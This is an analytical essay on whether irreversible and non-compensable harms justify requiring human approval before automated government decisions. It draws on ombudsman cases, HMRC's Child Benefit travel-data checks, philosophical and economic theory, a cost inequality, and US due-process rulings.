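# Irreversible and non-compensable harms as grounds for requiring human approval before automated action

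## Kinds of harm, and the choice between prior approval and later review

Under a rule requiring human approval before automated action, some steps proposed by software, such as stopping a benefit or detaining someone, must wait until a person agrees to them. Making every step wait would lose much of the speed that makes automation worthwhile, so the rule needs a way to select which steps it covers. One possible criterion is whether anyone could repair the harm from a mistake afterwards. An authority can correct some mistakes later or compensate for them with money, but it cannot give back a year spent in prison. The question is whether this difference can determine when a person must approve a step beforehand and when later review is enough.

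Software might mistakenly stop the housing benefit a local council pays to cover a tenant's rent. If somebody notices within the week and the council restores the money before the rent is due, the tenant may never hear about the mistake. If the council restores the same amount after the landlord has evicted her, it has made the same correction, but the payment does not undo the eviction.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Southampton City Council (19 017 103)* (2020) describes how Mr X, a council tenant living on a disability benefit, nearly lost his home after the council wrongly stopped his housing benefit. A note of 28 August 2018 recorded that officials had closed his disability claim in error. Two days later the council received notice that the claim had ended, and its computer automatically suspended his housing benefit and generated a letter asking for proof of income.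 At the end of September an assessor checked the file, missed the note and cancelled the housing benefit. Mr X was by then too unwell to open his post. When he came to the council's offices on 18 February, a court had issued a warrant and the eviction was three days away. Staff found the error the next day and backdated the benefit. Bailiffs still turned up on the 21st, and by his representatives' account the message calling them off arrived while they were talking to him.

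### Withdrawing a decision and replacing a loss

Whether an authority can withdraw a decision is a separate question from whether anyone can replace what the person lost while it stood. The council could easily withdraw its decision about Mr X, which took about a day once someone looked at it. But reinstating his benefit did not return the £446 he had paid in court costs, which the council refunded only as part of the ombudsman's remedy. The council also agreed to pay him £250 for time, trouble and upset, though it is much less clear what that sum replaced.

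An *irreversible harm* is a loss that remains after the decision that caused it is withdrawn. A *non-compensable harm* is a loss that no amount of money can replace. The court costs were irreversible but entirely compensable. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, covers harder cases by calling a loss irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state or when the available remedy is not enough. He adds that outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is enough.

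*Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, from Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, sets out which losses are compensated when authorities wrongly cancel someone's payments. Back payment covers the missing benefit. Compensation for direct financial loss covers what the gap cost the person, including amounts as small as a $15 late fee on a power bill. Compensation for non-financial loss covers physical or psychiatric injury and damage to reputation, but excludes grief, anxiety or humiliation unrelated to a compensated injury. This exclusion shows that harm can remain after an authority has paid everything it agrees it owes, although it is a policy choice and doesn't prove that money could never compensate for humiliation.

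The table applies both questions to six outcomes. It includes death, which is strictly an effect of a decision rather than a decision, because several of the other outcomes can lead to it.

| Outcome | Can the authority withdraw the decision? | Can anyone replace what the person lost meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Detention | Yes, by releasing the person | Lost wages, yes; the time, no |
| Deportation | On paper, though return may depend on another state | Fares and some earnings; not time away from family or injuries suffered abroad |
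| Child removal | Usually, until adoption or a similar step makes it permanent | No |
| Death | No | No |
| Benefit cut | Yes, with back payment | Fully before the first unpaid bill; partly once there is debt; often not after an eviction |
| Refused application | Yes, by granting it late | Mostly for a small loan; not for urgent treatment |

Nearly every row has some form of yes in the middle column, so an official who calls a decision reversible is usually right that the order can be reversed. But we can't infer from this what is in the right-hand column, where the rows differ most.

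The same gap arises in software engineering. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents (programs that change files, databases and accounts on someone's behalf) by how far a mistake can be undone. It sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever restores it can do so without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A benefits office easily meets the first two because it has the payment history and the power to reinstate payments. The third fails when the landlord acts on the missing rent. Deportation can also fail the second, if the person's return needs a foreign government's cooperation.

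Their database tests also showed that reversing an action can harm a third party. Deleting a table that an agent had created returned the database exactly to its starting state, but also erased a row that someone else had added in the meantime. Giving a re-let flat back to the old tenant similarly means removing a new one who did nothing wrong.

### How time moves a harm

The benefit row needs three answers instead of one because what can be replaced depends on when the correction arrives. Timing also changes how serious other harms in the table are. If the authority withdraws a deportation order before the flight leaves, the person may have lost some sleep and paid a lawyer, but if it withdraws the order a week later, the harm is among the most serious in the table.

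The time available to correct a mistake depends on a landlord, a court or an illness, and seldom on the authority that made it. It also varies from person to person. Mr X had fallen behind with his rent years earlier and had been under a suspended possession order since 2016, so missed payments were more dangerous for him than for a neighbour with a clean record. The notice that triggered the suspension concerned only his disability claim.

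Deadlines for reviewing automated decisions are not tied to when a person's rent is due. The UK data protection regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), gives an organisation up to one month to answer someone who challenges an automated decision, and two more months if the request is complex. A tenant who complains on the day her benefit stops could miss three monthly payments while the organisation stays within its deadline. The wait is far longer in Australia, where the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations began inviting compensation claims in October 2026 for cancellations dating as far back as December 2020.

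Delay also makes it harder to establish what caused a harm. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Waltham Forest (22 017 199)*, a tenant said the council had paid no housing benefit since April 2021, and the council traced the stop to a computer error. Her landlord evicted her in November 2022, but told the council that he wanted to sell and that the arrears were not the reason. That may be true, but after nineteen months it is hard to say what harm the error caused her, and anyone running a compensation scheme that requires proof of loss would still have to decide.

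### Checking before and checking after

*Prior approval* is a rule that an action proposed by software may not take effect until a person has agreed to it. *Retrospective review* means checking a decision after it has taken effect, by audit, complaint or appeal. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a required approval as a gate, because the process produces no output without the person. A power of veto is a switch, because the process runs by default and someone may interrupt it. A system that announces an action and carries it out unless somebody objects within the hour therefore lacks prior approval, even if staff watch the screen closely, because the action goes ahead when nobody responds. The distinction does not depend on how much time passes. A batch of decisions that waits a week for a signature is under prior approval. If software blocks a payment at noon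 and a clerk examines the block a minute later, that is retrospective review, because the block has already taken effect.

HM Revenue & Customs, the UK tax authority, has tried the same check both before and after stopping payments. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the authority matched flight records with Child Benefit claims to find people still claiming after moving abroad. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked for signs that the claimant still had a job in Britain. That removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment, and 61% of the enquiries that went ahead found an ineligible claimant. For the rollout in August 2025, the authority had only temporary staff, judged the employment check too complicated for them and moved it to the end. Payments stopped as soon as an enquiry opened, and the authority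 sent the letter asking for evidence at the same time. The claimant was ineligible in 38% of the matches investigated. In another 59%, the claimant was eligible or the match was removed because of employment evidence.

The fall cannot be attributed entirely to moving the check. The rollout also searched five years of travel, where the pilot had searched one, and the authority later let people confirm eligibility by telephone. Still, the employment records contained the same facts at the start and end of the process, and only checking them at the start could keep a family's payments from being interrupted. By April 2026 the authority had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each.

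Since March 2026 the employment check has come first again, and claimants have a month to prove eligibility before payments stop. Only the employment check resembles prior approval. The month gives claimants a valuable chance to object, but it puts the burden on the person at risk, and someone in Mr X's condition would have let the month pass without opening the notice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that codes AI incidents by who stood between the system and the people harmed, never counts the person harmed as the human in the loop, so it excludes this arrangement.

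An *adverse decision* takes something from the person it concerns, or refuses something they asked for. A *solely automated decision* is one in which no person had a meaningful part. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also a draft, interprets a meaningful part as requiring someone who has the authority to change the outcome and who considers the relevant data in every case before the organisation applies the decision. Spot checks are not enough because some cases go unchecked. How severe an effect must be before the law requires such a person is a separate question.

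An automated system can err by acting against someone when it should not (*wrongful action*) or by failing to act when it should (*wrongful inaction*). Prior approval guards against wrongful action by delaying the action, but the delay is harmless only if the situation in the meantime is tolerable. A tenant whose benefit continues while an official decides loses nothing, but a child in a violent home may suffer severe harm, as may an applicant with no income who is waiting for someone to confirm or overturn a refusal. The table's two questions therefore apply to wrongful inaction as well, and the answers can be just as bad.

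### Software that decides, recommends or ranks

The point at which human approval is useful depends on what the software does. Some software *decides*, meaning that its output is itself the action. The news agency AAP reported that the Australian welfare system automatically ended the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, although a person was supposed to consider each one's circumstances first. Southampton's computer likewise suspended Mr X's benefit automatically. The ICO, however, holds that software makes no decision of its own when it merely applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Suspending a benefit whenever a certain notice arrives might fit that description. *Whose Risks Count?* instead classes an automatic suspension as having no human in the loop. This classification is more useful for sorting harms, because the rent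 goes unpaid under either view.

When software cuts a benefit, the irreversible step usually comes later. Mr X would have lost his home through eviction, and people made those decisions. Council staff requested the warrant and a court issued it. Human approval could therefore be required before the payment stops or before the bailiffs go. Approval at the later point protects the tenant only if the approver checks the earlier decisions that led to the eviction. In Southampton the council was both landlord and benefits office, yet it pursued the case for months over arrears that its own error had caused.

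Other software *recommends* an outcome, which takes effect only after a person approves it. In detention cases, the irreversible harm begins almost as soon as the person signs, because even one night in a cell is time that can't be given back. Prior approval is meant for this arrangement, but its weakness is that the person may approve an outcome without reviewing the case properly. The assessor who cancelled Mr X's benefit had full authority to leave it in place, and the system contained a note that should have stopped the cancellation.

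Some software only *ranks* or flags cases, and people decide what to do next. Its part in any harm is hard to establish, because a ranking leaves few traces. Such software often uses a *risk score*, a number computed from records that ranks cases by the predicted chance of some outcome. The Independent's *Council threatens to evict woman after wrongly axing housing benefit* describes a tool that the British benefits ministry uses to mark some 400,000 of two million housing benefit claims as high risk. Councils then review those claims and decide. One London council wrongly stopped a mother's benefit in 2021, took her to court over arrears of about £20,000, and eventually conceded and paid her £19,281.06. In the meantime she had lost hair and sleep, and had twice received eviction notices while her child was in intensive care. Her lawyers suspect that the tool had flagged her, but the ministry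 could not confirm it, and the council attributed the mistake to an administrative error.

For cases at the top of a ranked list, the irreversible step comes after an investigation and a person's decision, so a rule can require approval before that step. Cases at the bottom may never be opened, which leaves no proposed action for anyone to approve. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. If the system does this without meaningful human involvement, the regulator treats the result as an automated decision. That seems right, because a patient wrongly ranked last is harmed by inaction, and the ranking is the decision that caused it.

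### What different kinds of evidence can show

Part of the case for sorting decisions this way is theoretical. Theory can show when it is better to wait before taking an irreversible step, and which assumptions the answer depends on, but not how large the harms are. Court rulings are useful because judges have had to choose between a hearing before the event and a remedy after it, and explain their choice. Legislation shows where lawmakers drew the line, though not whether they drew it well. One option they have used is to let software grant requests but not refuse them.

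The factual claims in the right-hand column of the table need testing. Natural experiments estimate cause and effect from chance differences in treatment, such as which judge was assigned a case. They can show whether detention or a child's removal causes losses that outlast the order, and whether benefit cuts lead to worse harms. Follow-up studies of people compensated for wrongful imprisonment can provide evidence of how much of their loss money can replace. Field trials of risk scores in child protection show what happens when staff receive a ranking they are free to disregard.

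Even if harms are classified soundly, a rule requiring human approval could still be useless if reviewers approve everything without checking it. Only records of how approval works in practice can show whether this happens. Evidence of harm from delay and inaction then has to be weighed against the harm that approval prevents, because some people are worse off for every day a decision is delayed.

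## Theoretical arguments for approval before irreversible action

If money could make up for every mistake, an agency could let its software act, wait for complaints and pay what it owed. Any argument for requiring approval beforehand has to explain what is wrong with that arrangement. Philosophers have mostly looked at what compensation does for the person who receives it, while economists have looked at the cost and accuracy of deciding early or late.

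### Why forbid what someone could pay for?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Nozick (1974) asks why a society should forbid any harmful act when it could allow the act and make the person responsible compensate the victim. He requires that compensation leave the victim no worse off, in her own judgment, than if the act had not happened.

Nozick reaches that conclusion through a case that is close to prior approval. A man who belongs to no protection agency believes that someone has wronged him and sets out to punish that person himself. The other person's agency could let him go ahead, check afterwards whether he was right, and penalise him if he was not. But by then its client may be badly injured or dead. Nozick thinks that a high enough chance of a mistake justifies stopping the punisher until the agency has established the facts.

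Some of Nozick's reasons for forbidding an act would hold even if the victim were sure to be fully compensated. Suppose a landlord would pay up to £5,000 to have a flat empty, and the tenant would leave for £3,000. If they negotiate, they will settle somewhere in between. If the landlord may evict her first and compensate her later, full compensation is £3,000 and he keeps the £2,000 gain. Nozick sees no reason why the whole benefit should go to the person who acted without asking. A court could try to award what the two would have agreed, but he thinks the best way to discover that figure is to let them negotiate.

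He also argues that compensating victims leaves other people's fear uncompensated. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm in a fall and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger threatened to break that same person's arm next month and pay him $2,000 for it, he would spend the month afraid. He would not be afraid of losing the use of his car on the same terms. An attacker can compensate his victim, but nobody compensates everyone else who feared being next. Similarly, a welfare office that fully repaid each wrongful cut would pay nothing to claimants who feared a cut but never received one.

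Allowing an act only if the victim is compensated in effect prohibits it when no amount of money could compensate for the injury. Nozick does not specify which injuries these are.

This reasoning needs some adjustment to fit automated decisions. Nozick is concerned with the victim's consent, but under prior approval an official agrees instead. The affected person's consent would be a useless test for adverse decisions, because someone who is not entitled to a benefit may refuse to give it up as firmly as someone who is. The case of the private punisher fits better because it requires a reliable procedure rather than the victim's consent. The argument from fear also covers more than irreversible harm. Nozick notes that people may dread humiliation even when they know they will be compensated. An approver who stops few mistakes would also give people little reason to feel safer.

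He also doesn't want to forbid everything that people do without consent. Sometimes nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be, or reaching the victim would be very expensive, and the act may still be well worth doing. Allowing the act and compensating the victim afterwards is then efficient, provided that people do not fear the act. But he doesn't think efficiency is enough when the benefit is marginal, and he concedes that he has no precise principle for how large the benefit must be.

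### Money for the same ends or for different ones

Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, argues that even generous payment can fail to justify what the state does to people. His argument does not rely on some losses being infinite or impossible to compare with money. Treating a loss as infinite would mean refusing to give up the smallest amount of the thing at stake for any gain in anything else, and hardly anyone values anything that way. If the loss and the money could not be compared, neither option would be better than the other, and one might as well settle an agonising choice by tossing a coin.

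He cares about what the compensation lets people do. It may give them another means to the same ends, as an artificial leg does for someone who wants to walk, or it may only offer them something else to enjoy, as a Mediterranean cruise does for a bereaved person.

Goodin argues that even if the cruise leaves her as well off overall, it leaves her *differently* off, so she still has a complaint. An economist may object that she has none, but Goodin compares her case to someone selling your house without asking, at an excellent price you would have accepted. You would still have a complaint, because you never agreed. People sell irreplaceable things, such as paintings, by choice, but when the state forces the exchange, it breaks up plans a person has built over years and pushes her towards ends she did not choose.

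Goodin holds that when something irreplaceable is at stake, prevention is better than compensation. The state should still pay if it fails to prevent the loss, and it may sometimes inflict such a loss for other good reasons, as when courts imprison murderers, whom they are not expected to compensate. But compensation cannot itself justify inflicting the loss. An agency therefore could not use its compensation scheme to justify letting software detain people unchecked.

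Lost years fit this account well. Suppose a court wrongly imprisons a man from age 25 to 40. Money can replace his wages and pay for training, which restores some of the means to ends he still has. But if he wanted to be a young father, or to look after a parent who died while he was in prison, no sum can make that possible. He may eventually use the award to build a good life, and might even say that he is no worse off on balance. By Nozick's definition, he would then be fully compensated. Goodin can explain why that verdict seems unsatisfactory. The man took up his new ends because the state had closed off the others.

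A lost childhood is harder for both accounts. Nozick's standard compares a person with how she would otherwise have been, and he admits to ignoring the general difficulties with such comparisons. These difficulties are acute for a girl whom the authorities wrongly take from her parents at age two. At twenty she will judge whether she is worse off with tastes and attachments that the removal helped to form. She may be glad of the family that raised her, but that would not show that the removal did her no wrong. Goodin's argument is also weaker for her than for the prisoner, because a two-year-old has no settled plans to disrupt. It clearly applies to her parents, who wanted to bring up this child during those years. For the girl, the simpler explanation may be that a childhood is not just a means to something else, so nobody can supply a substitute for it later.

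### Setting a price before or after

Lawyers and economists have asked a similar question about property. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways the law can protect what a person is entitled to. Under a property rule, nobody may take it unless the holder agrees to a price. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it by paying a value set by a court or other public body. A house can have both kinds of protection, since a private buyer needs the owner's agreement but the government can force a sale. Under the third rule, inalienability, a person may not sell what she is entitled to even if she wants to.

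Liability rules are useful because agreement can be too expensive. "Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" gives the example of a town that wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. Each owner values a plot at $8,000, or $8 million in total, and the park is worth $10 million to the townspeople. Everyone could gain from a sale, but if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, there will be no park. Letting the town buy the land at a publicly set price prevents this, but may underpay an owner who is attached to her land. Bargaining in advance is also impossible for car accidents, because drivers don't know whom they will hit.

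Calabresi and Melamed argue that a thief may not just pay the official value of what he steals because that value is only an estimate, so his willingness to pay it doesn't show that the thing is worth more to him than to its owner. Unlike a driver who causes an accident, the thief also knew what he would take and from whom, and could have asked. An agency about to stop a payment or detain someone knows this too, so a check beforehand is feasible. Its estimate of what a family loses through eviction is also likely to be much less accurate than a valuation of land. Both points favour a check before acting, although the underlying economics is disputed. According to *Optional Law in Property*, many later articles argue that, even when transaction costs are low, property rules are not more efficient than liability rules.

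*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares two ways to make people careful: holding them liable for any harm they cause, and setting safety standards they must meet before they act. Liability makes use of what people know about their own activities, since those whose mistakes would do more harm have more reason to avoid them. It works poorly if victims seldom sue or if the person responsible could not pay the full damages. A regulator can require precautions even then, but in this model it does not know how dangerous each person is, so it has to set one standard for all.

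Suppose, for example, that a check costs 50 and cuts the chance of a 10,000 loss from 2% to 1%. It saves 100 on average, so it is worth making. But if only three in ten victims claim compensation, the operator saves only 30 on average and so skips the check. A rule requiring the check solves that problem, but it wastes money when an operator's mistakes cost only 2,000, because the check then saves 20 and still costs 50.

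In Shavell's model, liability alone is enough if victims always sue and operators can always pay, and regulation alone is best if liability hardly affects behaviour. Between these extremes, it is best to use both. The compulsory standard can then be lower than it would be without liability, because the prospect of paying damages leads the more dangerous operators to do more than the standard requires.

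Government departments seldom run out of money, but when money cannot replace a loss, they pay too little in damages and have the same weak incentive to prevent harm as an insolvent firm. The tax authority paid about £63 to each person it compensated over Child Benefit, which gave it little financial reason to check earlier. Officials also pay damages with public money, so even full compensation might not change what they do.

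Checking after a decision often has lower administrative costs than checking before it. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists administrative cost among four factors that decide between liability and regulation, along with knowledge of the risk, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit. His *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) attributes the saving to timing, since regulators check compliance whether or not harm has occurred, while courts examine negligence only after harm. Similarly, an office that reviews only the decisions people complain about reads far fewer files than one that approves every decision. But it misses people who are unable to complain, such as Mr X, the Southampton tenant who was too unwell to open his post.

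### Waiting for better information

Checking early is worth more if someone is likely to learn something before the deadline. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained how this affects irreversible choices in a study of whether to develop natural land, and Claude Henry reached a similar result independently. An irreversible act prevents people from using what they learn later, and an average of the act's good and bad outcomes leaves out this loss. Economists call the value of still being able to use later information *option value*.

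Suppose, again with invented figures, that an office is 90% sure it should deport someone. A correct deportation is worth 100 and a wrong one is worth −800. Deporting the person now is worth 10 on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800), which would favor going ahead if the only alternative were to do nothing. But if the office can wait a week, at a loss of 5, for a document that settles the matter, it can deport the person only if the document confirms its view, and waiting is worth 85 (0.9 × 100 − 5). If it could instead fully reverse a mistake after the week, with a total loss of 20, acting immediately would be worth 88 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20) and there would be no reason to wait.

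All of the gain from waiting comes from the document. If the week brings nothing new, waiting is worth only 5, less than acting at once. Prior approval therefore has option value only if the approver has, besides the power to say no, further records, a reply from the person concerned, or at least enough time to find something in the file that the software missed.

### Comparing the two rules

One inequality can bring most of these considerations together. It compares the average cost per proposed action of relying on prior approval alone with that of relying on later review alone, using these quantities:

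- *p* is the share of proposed actions that are wrong.
- *H* is the harm that one wrong action does if nobody corrects it.
- *q* is the share of wrong actions that an approver stops.
- *a* is the share of wrong actions that later review reaches.
- *r* is the part of the loss that later review undoes, whether by restoring what the person had or by replacing it with money.
- *c* and *k* are the costs per proposed action of prior approval and later review.
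- *d* is the harm from delay, averaged over all proposed actions, including those where delay is harmless.

Under prior approval, every action incurs *c* and *d*. The approver misses a share 1 − *q* of the wrong actions, and these do their full harm. The average cost is therefore

*c* + *d* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H*.

Under later review, every wrong action takes effect. Review reaches a share *a* of them and undoes a part *r* of the loss in each, so it removes a fraction *ar* of the total harm. The average cost is

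*k* + *p*(1 − *ar*)*H*.

Prior approval does better when the first cost is lower than the second, which simplifies to

*pH*(*q* − *ar*) > *c* + *d* − *k*.

The left side is the extra harm that prior approval avoids, and the right side is the extra burden of using it. American courts weigh similar quantities when they decide whether someone must have a hearing first. The calculation assumes that approvers never block a correct action. If they sometimes do, the resulting loss belongs in *d*.

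Suppose that 5% of proposed actions are wrong, an approver stops half of those, and later review reaches 60% of them, so *p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.6. Let *c* = 40, *d* = 100 and *k* = 10. These figures are invented, and real ones would vary by kind of decision. The right side comes to 130.

If a wrong action causes a loss of 600 that can be fully refunded, *r* is 1 and the left side is 0.05 × 600 × (0.5 − 0.6), or −3, so later review is clearly better. If the wrong action leads to an eviction with an estimated loss of 20,000, and later review can undo only a tenth of that loss, *r* is 0.1 and the left side is 0.05 × 20,000 × (0.5 − 0.06), or 440. Prior approval is then better, although half of the wrongful evictions still go ahead.

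In the refund example, raising *H* would not strengthen the case for prior approval. Later review catches more mistakes than an approver would stop and repairs them completely, so the left side stays negative however large the loss. This supports using reversibility as a criterion, because a large loss that someone will reliably repair may need no prior approval.

But irreversibility alone does not justify requiring prior approval. If only 1% of the proposed actions in the eviction example were wrong, the left side would fall to 88, and later review would be preferable even though it could repair almost nothing. Prior approval also loses its advantage at the original 5% error rate if the approver stops fewer than about 19% of the wrong actions. The argument therefore depends as much on measured values of *q* as on any account of the harm.

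### Using both

An agency can use both rules by later reviewing decisions that someone has already approved. If later review reaches the same share of the mistakes that approvers miss, the average costs with the invented figures are as follows.

| Wrong action | Later review only | Prior approval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable loss of 600 | 22 | 155 | 156 |
| Eviction costed at 20,000 | 950 | 640 | 620 |

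For the eviction, adding later review prevents a further 30 in harm and costs 10. For the refundable loss, adding prior approval to later review costs 140 and prevents only 6 in harm. This suggests using later review as the general rule and adding prior approval where mistakes are common enough and cannot be repaired well.

The figures for using both approval and appeal may be too optimistic. Mistakes that get past an approver are probably harder to spot than the average mistake, and a later reviewer may be reluctant to overturn something a colleague has approved. Approvers may also take less care if they expect someone else to catch their errors. However, an agency can learn from successful appeals which kinds of action are often wrong, which it needs to know to decide where approval is worthwhile.

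### Is everything irreversible?

Nobody can give back an hour spent on the phone to a benefits office or a year spent in prison. If every lost hour counts, nearly all adverse decisions cause irreversible harm, and the category doesn't help distinguish among them. Sunstein accepts that every loss is literally irreversible because time runs in only one direction. In his work on environmental harm, he looks for narrower meanings that could still guide a decision, including the loss of an option worth keeping open and the loss of something so distinctive that nothing else can replace it.

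Later review cannot return the lost hour, but its *H* in the inequality is so small that the burden of prior approval would outweigh the benefit. A rule would therefore need a threshold for how serious a loss must be, as well as a test of whether anyone could repair it. Small losses can also add up. Nozick notes that many acts may each carry too little risk to worry anyone but carry a great deal together. If a claimant's payments stop by mistake every few months, the combined harm is greater than any one of those decisions would suggest.

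### When waiting does irreversible harm

Waiting to remove a child from a violent home can cause losses as permanent as those from a wrongful removal. Sunstein similarly observes that the money people spend on precautions under environmental rules is often irrecoverable. An argument that counts only the irreversible effects of acting would therefore favour delay, whatever the consequences of delaying.

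These losses belong in *d* in the inequality, and they can reverse the result. If the other figures from the eviction example stay the same, but one in twenty of the people who wait suffers a harm valued at 20,000, the average harm of delay rises from 100 to 1,000. The right side is then 1,030 and the left side 440, so requiring approval first would do more harm than good. The actual harm of delay has to be measured, and it probably varies a great deal between a benefit cut and a child protection case.

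Sometimes an agency can reduce both risks. It could remove a child for one night and have a senior person examine the case in the morning. This review is retrospective, but it happens while most of the possible loss is still avoidable. For an applicant with no income, the office could make interim payments until an official has looked at the claim. Nozick's discussion of drivers with epilepsy offers some support for this. He suggests that if others forbid someone to drive in order to protect themselves, they should compensate that person for the disadvantage, for example by covering taxi fares. A person who has to wait so that the system makes fewer mistakes overall has a similar claim to help in the meantime.

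### Putting a number on the harm

The most serious difficulty is assigning *H* a value at all. If no amount of money can replace a childhood, setting *H* at 20,000 or 2 million seems to assume that money can compensate for losing one, which the non-compensable view denies.

The value of preventing a loss differs from the value of a payment after it. Goodin takes an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a woman would pay $5,000 for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%. This implies that a healthy breast is worth $100,000 to her. Yet she might sensibly insure herself only for the medical bills, because insurance money would not restore what she had lost. Someone can therefore put a finite price on preventing a loss and still believe that money would not compensate for it.

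An agency should therefore also not base *H* on its record of payouts. Goodin objects to deciding whether to buy soldiers flak jackets based on how much their widows would be paid. A council would make the same mistake if it set the harm of a near-eviction at £250 because the ombudsman recommended that amount for Mr X's trouble.

An official could use the inequality without an exact figure for *H*. With the invented values for eviction, the two sides are equal when *H* is about 5,900, so the official would only have to judge whether a wrongful eviction is worse than that. Many people who would refuse to name a price for losing a home could still make that judgment.

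None of this answers the objection that the inequality adds up losses and benefits across different people. If delay is slightly inconvenient for enough people, it can outweigh one person's wrongful imprisonment, even though that person was never asked to bear the loss for the others' convenience. Setting a higher *H* makes this less likely but does not rule it out. People who think that everyone has a right to a check before the state locks them up could use the inequality to measure the burden of that check, but would require it even if the burden outweighed the benefit.

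## Court rulings on what must be heard before action is taken

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". It doesn't specify what that process is or whether it must happen before the taking, so judges have had to decide. Their rulings document their reasons well but are poor evidence of whether hearings prevent harm, because judges see only the people who sue and have no comparison group of similar people who were treated differently.

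### Welfare and the means to live while waiting

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), twenty New Yorkers challenged the way officials stopped welfare payments. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing counselling for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs. Officials restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, apparently without settling whether he used drugs.

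By the time of the ruling, New York City had something close to prior approval. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible had to discuss it with her and then persuade a supervisor. The supervisor sent the recipient a letter with the reasons, and she had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file and submit a written statement. If that official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped at once. The recipient could then have a full hearing before an independent state officer, and if she won, she received everything the city had withheld.

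The Court held that this was not enough. Someone who qualifies for welfare has little else to live on, so stopping it during a dispute may take away "the very means by which to live while he waits". Back payment arrives after the weeks in which the person needed to eat and pay rent. State rules required a hearing within ten working days and a decision within twelve more, but officials conceded they did not meet these deadlines. The Court added that people busy finding food are badly placed to challenge a bureaucracy. In the previous section's inequality, cutting off welfare lowers both *r*, the part of the loss that later review undoes, and *a*, the share of mistakes that review reaches.

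New York gave the recipient no chance to speak to the person deciding her case. The Court required that she be able to present evidence orally, question witnesses against her and bring a lawyer, and that the decision-maker have had no part in the decision under review. It did not trust the caseworker to present her side, since he had usually gathered the facts against her. A rule that an official must approve what software proposes gives the recipient less than *Goldberg* requires, and possibly less than New York was already giving her.

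The early hearing did not have to resemble a trial. A state could skip it by continuing to pay until the full hearing. An appeal has *suspensive effect* when it stops officials from carrying out a decision until the appeal is decided.

Mistakes in either direction were irreversible, so irreversibility alone cannot explain the result. The Court accepted that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people awaiting a hearing, since they would have no money to repay it. But it thought an eligible family's loss was much graver, and that the state could limit its own loss by holding hearings quickly. It also acknowledged earlier rulings that let officials seize spoiled food before hearing the owner, because waiting could have endangered the public.

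Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe and that the majority had based the rule on its own sense of fairness instead of the Constitution. He also predicted that if officials found it hard to take people off welfare, they would investigate longer before putting anyone on it, leaving new applicants destitute in the meantime. The case contained no evidence that could settle whether he was right, but if he was, protecting some people from wrongful action would expose others to more wrongful inaction.

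### Disability benefits and back payment

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing. George Eldridge had received them for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him that his disability seemed to have ended. He disagreed in writing, but the payments stopped. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but he sued instead, relying on *Goldberg*, and lost six to two.

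The majority set out three factors that courts still weigh:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that further safeguards would require.

These factors roughly match the quantities in the inequality. The first is the harm *H*, the second combines the error rate *p* with the share of errors *q* that an extra check would stop, and the third covers most of *c*. Judges weigh the factors without assigning them numbers.

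The Court thought a mistake would do less harm to a disabled worker like Eldridge than to a welfare recipient, and that a hearing was less likely to prevent it. People qualified for welfare by being poor, while a disabled worker might have savings, a pension or a spouse's wages, and could apply for welfare if he had none of these. Disability decisions also depended mainly on medical reports, which the Court thought officials could assess on paper, while welfare decisions more often depended on whether someone was telling the truth.

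The majority described Eldridge's only interest as getting the money without interruption, because he would receive all his missed payments if he won. But welfare recipients were also entitled to back payment, so it was a better remedy for Eldridge only assuming he could manage until it came. The Court acknowledged that the wait for a final decision exceeded a year. Earlier in the same opinion, when deciding whether he could sue before using up his appeals, it had also accepted that he plausibly claimed losses that back payment could not repair.

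In dissent, Justice William Brennan called the assumption speculative. According to LexPlug's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a summary for law students, he pointed out that after the payments stopped, a lender foreclosed on Eldridge's home and creditors repossessed his furniture. Brennan also wrote that the family had to sleep in one bed.

These losses did not change the outcome because the majority held that procedures should suit most cases, not rare exceptions. Any rule that sorts actions by type can overlook such exceptions. If most people on disability benefits have something to fall back on, a rule for the whole group will treat those who have nothing as if they did. An agency could reduce the problem by continuing payments to anyone who can show immediate need, but it would then have to check those claims too.

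The parties disagreed about how often officials made mistakes. Depending on which decisions they counted, between 3.3% and 58.6% were reversed. The higher figure covered only people who had appealed past an internal reconsideration, and they could add new evidence along the way. An agency that tried to estimate *p* from its own appeals would have the same difficulty.

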